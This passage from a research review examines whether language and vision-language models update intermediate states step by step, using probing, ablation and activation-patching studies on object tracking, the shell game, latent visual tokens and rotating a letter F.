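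The copied activations could change the object's encoded position mid-sequence, or they may only carry the word "right", which the model then uses like any other instruction. In the F example, changing the starting state distinguishes these explanations. Every problem in this task starts at (0, 0, 0), so the same check isn't possible.

An and colleagues also used a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few features chosen from a very large set. They report that removing the most important spatial features reduced accuracy by 14.5% on coordinates and 29% on facing direction, while removing non-spatial features had a negligible effect.

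The 29% drop is hard to reconcile with the paper's other results. The paper calls direction a case of "representational absence" because the probes found almost nothing and the Qwen models got only 23% to 28% of the answers right. An accuracy of 28% can't fall by 29 percentage points. If the drop is relative, 28% would fall to about 20%, or from 56 correct answers out of 200 to 40. Guessing would get 50 right on average, typically give or take about six, so much of that drop could be chance.

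Another problem is that the features were ranked by their influence on the output, so removing the top ones would tend to change the answers even if none of them encoded a direction. The models also favored common answers such as "north" and "east", and the removal may have altered that preference. A better control would be to remove features that influence the output just as much but are unrelated to direction.

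### Removing an angle from LLaVA

*Mental Rotation or Pattern Matching?* applies ablation to LLaVA-1.5-7B, a VLM, on a task of judging whether rotated 3D objects are the same or mirror images. The model's decision margin, or how strongly it favored one answer over the other, varied systematically with the angle of rotation, mainly when the object was rotated but not mirrored.

The researchers found a direction in the middle of the model that was related to the angle, and its activity varied with the model's behavior. As they removed more of this direction, the relationship between angle and margin became flatter. They cautiously interpret this as evidence of structured spatial processing that researchers can intervene on, and don't strongly claim that the model performs humanlike mental rotation.

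That caution is justified, because the correct answer doesn't depend on the angle. A model that judged every pair perfectly could have a flat relationship even before the direction was removed. The direction might only reflect how different the objects look, and a big difference might make the model more likely to answer "mirror image". In that case, removing the direction would remove a distraction. General damage could also flatten the relationship by making the model less certain at every angle.

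But if the model needs the angle to line the objects up, removing it should make rotated objects harder to judge, especially at large angles. The most useful test would therefore compare the model's accuracy at each angle before and after the ablation, and do the same when random directions are ablated instead.

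## Step-by-step updating and other ways to compute the same answer

A model can combine the rules before applying them to the F. A correct final state therefore doesn't show that the model took steps, and the model may not have been guessing even if it had no intermediate states.

In *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking*, Oh and Demberg (2026) told four text-only models with 3 to 12 billion parameters that box R contains a rabbit, box S a sock and box T a toy, and that someone swaps the items in R and S, then asked what box R contains. The models seem to keep their original record of the boxes rather than update it after the swap. When the question mentions R, they redirect the lookup to S and retrieve the sock from the sentence that first placed it there.

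In Gemma 2 9B, 38 of the 672 attention heads were enough to answer 89% of the questions, compared with 34% for random sets of heads. One group of these heads selects which box to read from. When Oh and Demberg made those heads attend as they would in a problem where the answer is in the other box, the model's answers shifted toward that box's original item. A probe for the updated contents just after the swap could therefore find nothing even when the model answers correctly. Most of these experiments involve a single swap, so they don't show what happens over a longer series of swaps.

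### Candidate methods for the F

Take an upright F and the operations R, M, R, R, which end at "mirrored, 90°".

A model that updates sequentially goes through the states "ordinary, 90°", "mirrored, 270°" and "mirrored, 0°". Each update depends on the previous state, so it has to happen in a higher layer than the one before. If the model updates the F at each operation's token, a probe should find s₁ at the first operation, s₂ at the next operation in a higher layer, and so on. The model could also make all the updates at the last position. Either way, with one update per layer, a thirty-layer model can handle at most thirty operations.

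Accuracy should fall well before that limit, because each update is another chance to make a mistake. If each update is right 95% of the time and mistakes never cancel out, accuracy is 86% after three operations and 60% after ten. Mistakes should also carry over, so a model that wrongly turns the F to 180° in the first step should end with the result of applying the other three operations to that wrong state.

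The associative method combines neighboring rules before applying them. The name comes from algebra, where an operation is associative if the grouping doesn't affect the result. R and M become "mirror, then turn 270°", and R and R become "turn 180°". The next layer combines these into "mirror, then turn 90°", which the model applies to the F. Each layer doubles the number of operations covered, so eight operations need three layers and 1,000 need ten. If a model uses this method, a probe should find composites of blocks that start partway through the sequence, such as the final R, R, which a model that updates sequentially never needs to compute.

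Error counts may not distinguish these methods. Combining n rules takes n − 1 operations, each of which could go wrong, so accuracy could fall at a similar rate. The methods differ more clearly in how many rules the model can handle before it runs out of layers.

The parity shortcut only checks whether the number of Ms is odd or even, which determines whether the F ends up mirrored. This cuts the eight possible answers to four. A model that then guesses the angle is right 25% of the time, however long the sequence is. A transformer can do this counting in a fixed number of layers, because attention can collect all the Ms at once.

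A slightly more complex count solves the whole problem. Each R counts as +90° if an even number of Ms comes before it, and as −90° otherwise. The model adds these turns to the starting angle and reverses the sign of the total if the number of Ms is odd. For R, M, R, R, this gives 90° − 90° − 90° = −90°, which becomes 90° after the reversal. In principle, this also takes a fixed number of layers, so a model doesn't have to update the F step by step even when the sequence is very long.

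Finally, a surface heuristic could count the Rs and Ms but ignore their order. The counts determine whether the F is mirrored and narrow its angle to two possibilities, 180° apart. The best rule of this kind is right for 75% of sequences of three operations, like the earlier probe that detected only the number of Ms. The rule's accuracy falls to 62.5% for sequences of five and approaches 50% as sequences get longer.

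| Method | What a probe should find | Where | Errors as the number of steps grows |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sequential updating | Every intermediate state | In a higher layer for each step, at successive operations or all at the last position | Increase with each step, then sharply when the layers run out; mistakes carry over |
| Associative method | Composites of neighboring operations, in blocks of two, four, eight and so on | At the end of each block, one layer higher each time the block doubles | Few until the layers run out, if each combination is reliable |
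| Parity shortcut | Whether the F is mirrored, but not its new angle | In the same early layers for any length | Stay at 75%, always with the right mirrored label |
| Complete count | Whether the F is mirrored, and the running total of signed turns | In a fixed number of layers, with the total at the last position | Depend on how well the model counts |
| Order-blind heuristic | The numbers of Rs and Ms | In a fixed number of layers, probably at the last position | Rise toward 50%, with the angle always wrong by 180° |

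Sequential and associative models can be distinguished by the layer where a probe first decodes each intermediate state. That layer rises by one with each operation if the model updates sequentially, and by one with each doubling of the number of operations if it is associative. Decoding the states is not enough to identify sequential updating. Each position in an associative model can combine all the operations up to that point, so the state after every operation may be decodable there too.

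### Models trained to rearrange objects

Li, Guo and Andreas (2025), in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, looked for these patterns in text-only models they trained on the task, most with 160 million parameters. Each problem is a sequence of 100 rearrangements of three or five objects, and the model has to give the order after each one. (Belinda Li, who led this study, is not the Li who led the Othello-GPT study.)

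The three-object version is very similar to the F problem. The six possible orders of the objects correspond to the six ways of placing a triangle on its own outline. Moving every object round one place is like turning the triangle by 120°, and swapping two objects is like mirroring it. The parity of the swaps (whether their total number is odd or even) therefore indicates whether the triangle is mirrored.

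To see how information moved through the layers, Li and colleagues used pairs of sequences that differed only in the first rearrangement. At a single layer, they copied activations for the first k positions from the original run into the altered one and checked whether this restored the original answer. In a sequential model, the effect of the first rearrangement moves one position per layer, so the smallest k that works is 1, 2, 3, 4 in successive layers. In an associative model, it is 1, 2, 4, 8. The results fit the doubling pattern, and the number of steps after which probes could decode the order also grew roughly exponentially from one layer to the next.

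Some models used the associative method alone. Others used what Li and colleagues call the parity-associative algorithm, which computes the parity in early layers and works out the rest associatively. Several kinds of evidence separate the two groups:

- In parity-associative models on the three-object task, a probe at about the second layer gave the correct order a probability of one third. This is what we would expect if the model knew only the parity, because three of the six orders share each parity.
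- These models had attention heads that focused on rearrangements with odd parity. The strongest did so at 90% of the sequence lengths tested, compared with 3% for the strongest head in an associative model.
- When the two sequences in a pair had different parities, copying activations from middle layers could bring back part of the original answer but with the wrong parity. The model had already collected the parity at the last position, which the researchers hadn't changed.

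The third result is the most useful because it is causal. It shows that the model computed the parity separately from the rest of the answer.

Both groups were accurate up to some sequence length and much less accurate beyond it. In the parity-associative models, the parity stayed correct on longer sequences than the order did. The associative models usually did better on long sequences. Changing only the order of the training examples could change which method a model learned, so models with the same architecture and task can compute the answer differently.

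The study found no sign of sequential updating, but its design made such a finding unlikely. The main model has 12 layers, so it can't make 100 updates at one per layer, while the associative method needs only seven layers. A thirty-layer VLM has enough layers to apply three operations one at a time. Li and colleagues also note that a model using a given algorithm must show the corresponding patterns, but that showing the patterns doesn't prove the model uses the algorithm. They probed for the order and its parity. Probing for composites of blocks in the middle of a sequence would test the associative method more directly.

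Researchers can also study these methods by making some of them harder to use. *Shortcut Solutions Learned by Transformers Impair Continual Compositional Reasoning* (2026) uses the same triangle operations but shuffles the steps in the input to discourage trivial solutions. Adjacent steps in the text are then often not consecutive in the chain, so a model can't just combine neighboring positions.

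### Language models without special training

Models that have not trained on a task may not learn such an orderly method. Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested existing text-only models in *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* Each text described seven boxes, gave instructions to put in, remove or move objects, and ended with an unfinished sentence such as "Box 1 contains the".

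In CodeLlama 13B, probes at the last token predicted whether an object was in the box in question with almost 90% accuracy, compared with about 50% for guessing. Probes for the location of every object stayed below 30%, compared with about 12% for guessing. Both accuracies cover only objects that the text mentions. The box's earlier contents also didn't become decodable in lower layers than its final contents, although they should have if the model updated the box layer by layer. Tang and colleagues conclude that the model collects the relevant information in parallel, and only after the text specifies which box matters.

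They also found that the model uses a surface heuristic: when the text says to remove an object from a box, the model marks the object as removed everywhere. This works in the standard test because each object appears only once. But it should fail if the text says to remove a hat from Box 0 when the hat is in Box 3. In 84% of such cases, CodeLlama wrongly left the hat out of Box 3, and the much larger Llama 3.1 70B did so in 49%. Erasing the mark from CodeLlama's activations brought the missing object back in 66% of its failures.

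The heuristic can also ignore order. When the text described removing a peach from one box and then putting it in another, CodeLlama omitted the peach 62% of the time, compared with only 1% for Llama 3.1 70B. These results are convincing because the researchers predicted specific mistakes from the activations and then found them. A similar study of the F would look for angles that are wrong by exactly 180°.

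But the conclusion about parallel processing may not carry over to the F. Each instruction about the boxes names an object, so a model can look up the few instructions that matter. Tang and colleagues suggest this may explain why their models didn't combine operations layer by layer the way Li and colleagues' models did. But in the F problem, every operation applies to the same letter.

### Step-by-step updating in hidden vectors

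In latent chain-of-thought, a language model produces a few extra vectors before it answers, in place of written reasoning. Liang and Pan (2026), in *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?*, studied one such method, called CODI. Their main model was a three-layer, text-only model trained on the task. During training, one version of the model writes out every step, while another learns to reach similar activations using six hidden vectors.

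The task is to update a number by multiplying it by the next input, adding 1 and keeping the remainder after division by 50:

sₜ = (sₜ₋₁xₜ + 1) mod 50

With two updates, the model did work step by step. The intermediate number was decodable from all six hidden vectors, and the answer depended on it. Liang and Pan took activations from a second problem with the same last input but a different intermediate number. When they copied these into the first hidden vector, the model gave the second problem's answer 80% of the time. Copying them into the sixth had no such effect, even though the number was still decodable there, so the model must have used the number earlier. The last input reached the answer position by a separate route, and the model combined it with the intermediate number there.

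With three updates, both intermediate numbers were usually decodable, but with four or more, only the last one or two were. Increasing the number of hidden vectors to 20 didn't make the model go through more steps.

Liang and Pan attribute this to the information each update erases. For example, multiplying by 10 and keeping the remainder after division by 50 leaves only five possible results, so ten different numbers lead to each one. Of the 49 possible inputs, 29 erase some information in this way. The answer therefore often depends mainly on the last few inputs, and a model can do well without tracking the earlier numbers.

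No input erases anything if the divisor is a prime number such as 41. With prime divisors, accuracy dropped sharply and the last intermediate number was no longer decodable. A second task, with updates taken from lookup tables, showed the same contrast on long sequences.

Rotating or mirroring the F doesn't erase information either, because each operation turns its eight possible states into eight different states. The F problem is therefore like the harder tasks, in which an early operation can always affect the answer. But in those tasks, the absence of intermediate states was associated with poor performance, so it isn't evidence that another method worked. The F problem also has far fewer states, and a model can solve it by counting.

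### Problems that take people longer

Budny, Ghods and colleagues (2025), in *Visual serial processing deficits explain divergences in human and VLM reasoning*, propose that VLMs struggle with many visual tasks because they can't work through an image step by step. They used human response time to estimate how much of this serial processing a problem needs, and predicted that VLMs would do worst where people are slowest.

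They tested four VLMs from 2025 or earlier on finding the odd shape out, counting objects and judging whether two letters at different angles were the same or mirror images. People took longer to compare letters at larger angles, as in Shepard and Metzler's experiment. The models were less accurate at the angles where people took longer, with a correlation of −0.88 between accuracy and human response time for angles up to 90°. In the odd-one-out task, the correlation across 37 geometric concepts was −0.73.

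Across all the letter problems, the models got 56.7% right, compared with 79.6% for people and 50% for guessing. Asking the models to reason in writing raised their score only to 56.9%, and three models trained for reasoning scored 58.1%. On a harder set, OpenAI's o3 scored 88.8% when it could use tools such as cropping and rotating the image, compared with 75.2% for people and 48.4% for reasoning models without tools.

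Budny and colleagues see the improvement with tools as causal evidence that VLMs lack serial processing. But a tool that rotates the image does the hard part of the task, so the model only has to compare two letters in the same orientation. The result shows that rotation is the obstacle. It doesn't show that the model would succeed if it could take more steps.

Another, simpler explanation for the correlation is that letters at very different angles look less alike, which makes them harder to match by any method. Mason and colleagues found that classifiers trained on vision encoders also did worse at larger angles, even though the classifiers didn't rotate anything in steps.

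The size of an angle is also a poor measure of the number of operations. A 180° turn can be a single operation, and a model needs more steps for it than for a 30° turn only if it breaks large turns into smaller ones. A better experiment would compare one 180° turn with two 90° turns. In VRUBench, accuracy tends to fall as the number of turns increases, but sequential updating, errors in combining the turns, and simple heuristics could all produce that decline.

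### The shell game in VLMs

No published study appears to have tested which of these methods a VLM uses to rotate and mirror a shape. The closest evidence comes from the shell game, in which someone hides a ball under one of several identical cups and then swaps the cups. The ball's position is the state, and each swap is a rule that changes it.

Liu and Lee (2026), in *Can Vision-Language Models Solve the Shell Game?*, found that VLMs did little better than guessing on videos with three objects and five swaps. Accuracy dropped substantially after one swap. With two cups, a model only has to work out whether the number of swaps is odd or even, but the models still did no better than chance. They may have been unable to count the swaps, or may not have detected them correctly.

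Liu and Lee also proved that, with five or more objects, the task is among the hardest problems in the complexity class NC¹. If a widely held conjecture is true, no transformer with a fixed number of layers can solve these problems for inputs of every length without writing out intermediate steps. The proof doesn't cover three cups or the F, where a fixed number of layers can be enough, but a model may not learn such a solution. When Liu and Lee trained a 3-billion-parameter VLM on 500 videos labeled with only the final answers, its accuracy was still at chance after 60 passes through the data.

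Ye, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Recurrent Vision Language Models Solve the Shell Game*, had more success by training Qwen3.5-4B to name the ball's position throughout the game, not just at the end. The model then solved every game with 5 swaps and 91.6% of games with 10, but only 38% of games with 50, where guessing would solve 33%.

Linear probes suggest that this happens because the model runs out of layers after about ten swaps. The first layer from which the ball's position could be decoded rose by about one attention layer for every two swaps. Qwen3.5-4B has eight attention layers, separated by layers that carry a running memory. This pattern looks like sequential updating, although Ye and colleagues don't compare it with the associative method.

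The reported correlation of 0.96 between the number of swaps and the layer doesn't distinguish step-by-step updating from doubling, because over ten swaps the logarithmic curve that doubling would produce has a correlation of 0.95 with a straight line. The early limit is better evidence against doubling, because doubling in each of eight attention layers could cover 256 swaps.

It is unclear why this model seems to update sequentially while the small models of Li and colleagues combined their operations associatively, since both studies trained models to report the state along the way. One possible reason is that the VLM has to follow only one ball, so it never needs to represent how a series of swaps would rearrange all the cups.

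Ye and colleagues then changed the architecture to let each attention layer use its own output from earlier frames, so the model no longer needs a higher layer for each update. After training on games with up to 30 swaps, it scored 99% on games with 50 swaps. The researchers could now decode the ball's position after the fourth attention layer throughout games of 100 swaps.

Probes inside that layer almost perfectly decoded the current swap at the input, the ball's previous position after attention, and its new position at the output. These are the parts of the update sₜ = gₜ(sₜ₋₁), all within one layer. During training, the model's answers also began to follow from its own previous answers, even before they became accurate. The share of answers that matched the result of applying the current swap to the previous answer rose from 28% to 92%. Sequential updating predicts this pattern because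 a mistake at one step carries over to the next.

The researchers also copied the attention layers' stored memory from one game into another partway through, and 98% of the later answers switched to those of the game the memory came from. This resembles the mid-sequence edit proposed for the F, although the copied memory contains more than the ball's position.

These results show that a VLM can learn to update a state step by step if its architecture and training encourage this, but not that an ordinary VLM would do so with a shape, whose orientation has to change as well as its position. Researchers would probably have to train a VLM on the task before running the same probes on the F, because the small open models did so badly on Wang and colleagues' upside-down strings.

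## Intermediate states produced as text, latent tokens or images

A VLM can produce a record of an intermediate state, which becomes part of its input, instead of keeping every state in its activations. The record can be a sentence, a generated picture or a short series of latent visual tokens, which are vectors that the model never turns into words. Each record occupies new positions at the end of the sequence, so it can represent the turned F even though the original image tokens can't.

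States recorded as text, latent tokens or images are easier to study than those in ordinary activations because researchers know where to look. They can check whether the recorded state is correct, and they can change it to see whether the model's answer depends on it.

### Written steps

A VLM may write correct intermediate states without using them to reach its answer. Suppose it is asked to apply R, M, R to an upright F and writes "ordinary, 90°", then "mirrored, 270°", then "mirrored, 0°". All three states and the final answer are correct. However, the picture and the instructions are still in the sequence, and the model can attend to them when it answers. It may have combined the rules into M, mirrored the F once, and written out the steps only because its training data contained worked solutions. Qwen3-VL-32B's large gain from written reasoning in VRUBench doesn't show that it used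 the states it wrote, because extra tokens give a model extra computation regardless of their content.

*CausalSpatial* (2026) tested whether written reasoning was responsible for models' mistakes on spatial questions by having them answer before explaining, so the explanation couldn't affect the answer. Answering first didn't consistently improve accuracy. The models could also write fluent, coherent explanations when they had misread the picture, so the quality of an explanation is little evidence of how they reached their answers.

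A better test is the written equivalent of editing the activations halfway through. The researcher stops the model after the first step, changes "ordinary, 90°" to "ordinary, 180°" and lets it continue. If the model works from what it has written, it should apply M and R to the edited state and answer "mirrored, 270°". If it works from the picture and the instructions, it should still answer "mirrored, 0°". (It might also notice the mistake and correct it, but that would usually show in the text.)

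The test also needs a control edit that leaves the correct answer unchanged. *Vis2State* (2026) includes one in an experiment on programs that solve visual puzzles from an explicit description of the puzzle's state. It replaced only the description in 400 questions that the programs had answered correctly, once with a state that changes the answer and once with one that doesn't. The programs usually responded correctly to both. But they ran without the VLM, so this doesn't show whether a VLM would follow its own edited text while it still has the picture as input. For the F, the control would have to be a rewording, such as "an ordinary F on its side, with its arms pointing down", because any different state would lead to a different final state.

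*Seeing Right, Writing Wrong* (2026) describes edits to the text that VLMs write about spatial relations in a picture. When the researchers corrected the first relation a model had written, five of the six models scored 14.3 to 34.9 points higher than when they answered directly. The paper concludes that once a VLM has written down a relation, it takes its answer from that text instead of the picture. This would explain why written reasoning sometimes lowers accuracy. In three sets of questions about objects that hide one another, the written reasoning ended in a false relation in 57% of the cases where a model was right when answering directly but wrong after reasoning in writing.

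The researchers also swapped the picture for one that contradicted a relation the model had correctly described. Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon followed the new picture. Qwen3.8-Max, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and HY4 followed their earlier description, as the open models did. The difference may come from the reasoning settings rather than the models themselves, because Claude and GPT reasoned again before answering, while the models that followed their earlier description apparently ran with reasoning switched off.

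*Imagination Helps Visual Reasoning, But Not Yet in Latent Space* (You Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports an even stronger dependence on text. The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter VLM, CapImagine, to describe in words what a helpful extra picture would show, such as a close-up of part of a photo. They then deleted its answer, had another language model rewrite the description so that it led to a wrong conclusion, and let CapImagine answer again. Accuracy fell from 85.9% to 22.5% on V\*, a test about small details in large photos, and from 74.1% to 24.0% on a similar test. Both of the lower scores are below what guessing would give, so CapImagine must often have followed the false text.

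Both studies show that written text can determine a VLM's answer, but their edits more or less supply the conclusion, and neither task requires the model to apply a rule to the state it has written. The edit to the first step of R, M, R would test whether the model applies a rule in this way.

### How models learn to produce latent visual tokens

Latent visual tokens are meant to help a model reason about things that are hard to describe in words, such as irregular shapes, by letting it use the same kind of vectors that it uses for images. The model first writes a marker that opens a latent block. Inside the block, it feeds its top-layer vector back in as the next input instead of turning it into a word. After a fixed number of vectors, often between 6 and 12, a closing marker ends the block and the model returns to writing text. The hidden vectors that Liang and Pan studied in CODI work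 in much the same way, except that they replace written steps and do not involve images.

Viveiros, Gonçalves and colleagues (2026), in *What's Holding Back Latent Visual Reasoning?*, describe the usual training recipe. Each example comes with a helper picture, which in most existing datasets is a crop of the relevant part of the image. A vision encoder turns this picture into vectors, and averaging reduces them to K target vectors, z\*₁ to z\*ₖ. The model learns to predict the text and to produce vectors ẑ close to the targets:

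loss = text loss + γ · (1/K) Σₖ d(ẑₖ, z\*ₖ)

Here d measures the distance between two vectors, and γ sets its weight. A later stage usually drops the distance term and rewards the model for correct answers.

This formula doesn't force the model to use the latent tokens. The model can reduce the distance term by matching the targets and the text loss by using the original image. Most methods also give the model the target vectors while it learns to write the answer. After training, there is no helper picture, so the model must use its own vectors, which may be much worse.

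### Replacing the latent tokens

Viveiros and colleagues tested four such models, LVR, LanteRn, Monet and ILVR, with 3 or 7 billion parameters. They replaced the latent tokens with vectors from an unrelated picture, random noise or zeros, or closed the block immediately, leaving it empty. On V\* and another visual benchmark, every model had at least one replacement that kept its accuracy within 2 percentage points of normal. Picking the best of four replacements is a lenient standard, but the team also found that no model did significantly better with its own latent tokens than with all four replacements.

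One uninformative replacement that preserves accuracy is enough to show that the model doesn't need the information in its latent tokens. A replacement that lowers accuracy is harder to interpret. For example, replacing the latent tokens with zeros cut the accuracy of one version of Monet from 76% to 41% on VisCoT, a dataset used to train several of these models. But leaving the latent block empty gave 78%, so the zeros must have disrupted the model in some other way.

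The models also gained little from correct latent tokens. When Viveiros and colleagues supplied the target vectors on VisCoT, accuracy rose by at most 4 points. They suspected that this was because a crop contains nothing that isn't already in the original image. To test this, they trained versions of LanteRn on three kinds of data:

- ordinary VisCoT examples
- the same examples with the relevant region hidden in the input image but visible in the helper picture
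- a rotation task with shapes like Tetris pieces, where the model sees a shape before and after a turn and has to pick the result of applying the same turn to another shape

| Latent tokens supplied | Ordinary images | Region hidden | Rotation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| From the correct helper picture | 79% | 75% | 86% |
| From an unrelated picture | 78% | 61% | 30% |
| Noise | 79% | 59% | 26% |
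| Zeros | 80% | 59% | 25% |
| *Separate model trained with meaningless placeholders* | 79% | 59% | 34% |

So a VLM can learn to use latent tokens if they contain something it can't easily get from the image. The rotation result is the most relevant to the F, but the 86% isn't evidence that the model can rotate a shape, because the helper picture already shows the rotation.

When the model had to produce its own latent tokens for the rotation task, it scored 33%, about the same as the model with placeholders. Guessing would give 25%. Its latent tokens were nearly identical across problems, with an average cosine similarity of 0.98. When the researchers ranked the target vectors of all 400 test problems by similarity to the latent tokens the model produced for a problem, the correct target was in the top ten 2.2% of the time, compared with 2.4% by chance. This model's answers did depend on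 its latent tokens, but it couldn't produce the correct ones.

Li and colleagues found the same lack of variety in LVR, Monet and another method, Mirage. Latent tokens at the same position in the block were very similar across different pictures, questions and even tasks, and became more alike toward the end of the block. Replacing all of Monet's latent tokens with a single fixed vector raised accuracy by 0.5 points on V\* and lowered it by 1.0 and 0.7 points on two other benchmarks.

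They also tested whether Monet's latent tokens contain visual information. They wrote 30 multiple-choice questions about the same parts of the photos but different attributes of the objects. Answers based on the latent tokens alone were less accurate than guesses based on the text of the question. With the photo, Monet got 76.67% right. This is fairly weak evidence that the latent tokens contain no visual information. A token that recorded only what the original question asked about would also fail the test, and the model may be unable to answer without an image. A linear probe for the original answer would be a fairer test.

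### Contents, markers and format

Training with latent tokens often improves accuracy, which is puzzling if the tokens contain so little. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Visual Memory*, looked for the source of the improvement by separating the effects of the vectors inside the latent block (the slots), the two markers around it, and its format, meaning its presence, position and length. They studied Monet, ILVR and their own method, MVH, each at two stages of training. MVH trains the slots to represent both the whole picture and the details relevant to the question, so the contents of its slots should be the most likely to affect accuracy. Its slots varied more between examples, with an average similarity of 0.68, versus 0.96 to 0.97 for the other two methods.

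The contents still made little difference. Replacing them changed average accuracy by at most 2.7 points. In another test, Guo and colleagues blanked the image but inserted the slots that the model had produced when it could see it. For MVH after its first stage, accuracy was 84.5% with the image, 22.8% without it and 27.6% with the inserted slots, so the slots recovered only 7.8% of what the model had lost. (Few examples qualified for this test, so the figure is imprecise.)

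They also copied slots from one real run into another, which avoids unnatural vectors. The model gave the answer from the run the slots came from in 5.3% to 12.7% of cases. Random guessing would have matched that answer 25% of the time, but a model that ignored the copied slots and kept giving its own correct answer would match it less often.

The markers mattered much more than the contents, at least in some models. Setting their vectors to zero lowered the accuracy of MVH and ILVR after the first stage by 58.5 and 65.1 points. In nearly every run on V\*, both models then kept opening new latent blocks and never finished. Monet and the later version of ILVR were hardly affected. In most versions of MVH and ILVR, an empty pair of markers was enough for the model to solve 78% to 100% of the questions it got right with latent tokens but wrong without a latent block. Some of these may be borderline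 questions where almost any change to the input would have changed the answer, but the result fits the small effect of the contents.

This helps explain the results of Viveiros and colleagues. Their empty block removed the contents but kept both markers, which cause some models to switch modes. Guo and colleagues also found that MVH and ILVR attend to a narrower part of the image while producing latent tokens than while answering, which might help them re-examine the image. However, imposing this attention pattern was not reliably better than imposing equally narrow attention on random places. Guo and colleagues don't rule out that the latent positions provide useful extra computation.

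### A close match to the target is not enough

Researchers often judge latent tokens by their cosine similarity to the target vectors. In *Cosine Misleads*, Zhang, Fang and Liang (2026) tested this measure on five 3-billion-parameter versions of LVR that had the same base model and training data but learned their latent tokens in different ways. (XiuYu Zhang is not the Zhang who led the study of repeated images.)

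| Version | Similarity to target | Accuracy on V\* | Probe at the latent token | Probe at the answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Standard | 0.555 | 70.2% | 32.5% | 69.1% |
| Noise added in training | 0.556 | 71.7% | 41.9% | 66.0% |
| Target dropped midway | 0.464 | 69.6% | 33.0% | 64.9% |
| Two-stage block | 0.777 | 57.1% | 35.6% | 50.2% |
| Three-stage block | 0.769 | 57.1% | 34.6% | 48.7% |

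Across the five versions, similarity and accuracy had a correlation of −0.94, but this comes almost entirely from the gap between the two versions with staged blocks and the other three. Among those three, accuracy rises slightly with similarity. The staged versions may do worse for some reason other than their higher similarity. The experiment does show that latent tokens can match their targets much better while the model becomes much less accurate.

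The probes, which are the fairer test that Li and colleagues' questions required, predict the letter of the correct option. They did well at the answer position but scored between 32.5% and 41.9% at the latent token. A probe that always chose A would score 37%, because A was correct in 71 of the 191 questions, so there is little sign that the latent tokens contain the answer in a linear form. Replacing them with zeros, noise or another example's vectors changed accuracy by at most about four points.

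Yet the five versions differ in accuracy by up to 14.6 points. Zhang and colleagues explain that the same weights produce both the latent tokens and the answer. Training a model to imitate a helper picture changes those weights, which can make its answers better or worse even if it ignores the latent tokens when it answers. Higher accuracy after this kind of training is therefore not evidence that the model reasons with the states it produces.

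### Forcing the model to use its latent state

All the models so far can look at the original image when they answer. Park, Jung and Kang (2026), in *Reason Through the Latent! Making Latent Visual Reasoning Necessary*, built a model called CVRR that can't. It starts from Qwen2.5-VL-7B and works in three steps:

1. The first 21 layers process the image and the question as usual. The vectors at the question's tokens become the latent state.
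2. The model runs one layer three more times. Each time, it updates the latent state while the image vectors stay the same, so it can look at the image again.
3. The model discards the image vectors and everything else that depends on the image, apart from the final latent state. The remaining layers produce the answer from that state and the text of the question.

Park and colleagues chose the starting point based on a test of the original model. When they passed only the question's vectors from a middle layer to the later layers, accuracy on V\* was 75.4%, compared with 75.9% when they also passed the image vectors. Accuracy was 35.6% when they computed the question's vectors without the image. So by that layer, the question's tokens contained nearly all the visual information the model needed. This agrees with the text-mediated route that Salazar and colleagues found.

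CVRR scored 81.2% on V\*, slightly above the original model's 79.6%. Six other latent methods, retrained so that they also had no access to the image when answering, scored at most 39.8%, little better than a model without the image. The comparison is somewhat uneven because CVRR's initial state is already rich in visual information. When Park and colleagues initialized the state with the text-only vectors instead, accuracy fell to 37.2%, even though the updates still had access to the image.

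Replacing CVRR's final state with one from an example with a different answer lowered accuracy from 81.2% to 14.0%. As Park and colleagues say, the design guarantees that the answer depends on this state. The same is true of their test with pairs of pictures that share a question but have opposite answers. Swapping the states within each pair lowered accuracy from 73.3% to 26.7%. Because the question is the same, the later layers receive the same input as for the other picture and must give that picture's answer, so every right answer becomes wrong and every wrong one right.

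The more informative experiments test what the repeated updates contribute. On the paired pictures, CVRR got both questions right for 52.7% of pairs. A version retrained without access to the image during the updates got 18.0%, so that access clearly helps. A version with no updates got 22.7%, but it also had no trained parts, so some of that gap may be due to training. With only one update, CVRR got 50.7%, so a long chain of steps can account for little of its score.

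None of these benchmarks requires the model to transform an object, and there are no labels to compare CVRR's latent state with. The answer depends on the latent state, but we don't know whether that state ever describes an object at a particular step.

### Generating the next visual state

The model that Viveiros and colleagues trained on rotations could use a correct state but couldn't produce one. Zha, Wang and colleagues (2026) addressed this problem with WM-VLM, which adds a four-layer branch to Qwen2.5-VL-7B to generate visual states. The model first writes an action, such as a rotation. The branch then starts from random noise and gradually turns it into 361 vectors that should match what the vision encoder would produce for a picture of the result. These vectors join the sequence, and the model can then write another action or give its answer. This closely matches the update sₜ =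 gₜ(sₜ₋₁), with the action as the rule and the vectors as the new state.

In the first stage of training, the branch learns to predict the next state while the rest of the model stays fixed. In the second, the language model learns to answer from the states the branch generates, so it doesn't come to rely on perfect states that are unavailable after training. When Zha and colleagues trained both abilities together from the start, accuracy stayed close to chance.

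The tests are two- and three-dimensional versions of the Tetris-like task, with four options per question. To check the generated states, Zha and colleagues compared each one with the correct states for all the test problems and recorded how often the closest match was the correct state for its own problem.

| Test | Text-only model, fine-tuned | WM-VLM | Right state is closest | WM-VLM with random states |
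| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2D, similar to training | 48.3% | 87.5% | 96.5% | 23.5% |
| 2D, different from training | 46.2% | 75.0% | 53.0% | 20.8% |
| 3D, familiar shapes | 71.8% | 91.0% | 65.8% | 23.3% |
| 3D, new shapes with a familiar number of cubes | 44.5% | 66.3% | 20.8% | 25.0% |
| 3D, shapes or numbers of cubes not in training | 55.5% | 71.8% | 13.4% | 20.4% |

On familiar 2D problems, the state WM-VLM generates is almost always closest to the correct one, and the model's answers depend on that state. Replacing the state with zeros lowers accuracy in the first row even further, to 14.0%. Scores below the 25% expected from guessing suggest that the zeros also disrupt the model's output. Shuffling the 361 vectors lowers accuracy only to 81.5%. Zha and colleagues attribute this to the vectors exchanging information while the branch generates them, so each one already encodes its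 place in the picture.

The 3D results are less clear. In the last row, the right state is the closest match only 13.4% of the time, but WM-VLM still answers 71.8% of the questions correctly. Even when the closest match is the wrong state, it gets 69.5% right. Many of the shapes may look so alike that the matching test is too strict. Alternatively, the model may need only an approximate result to eliminate the wrong options.

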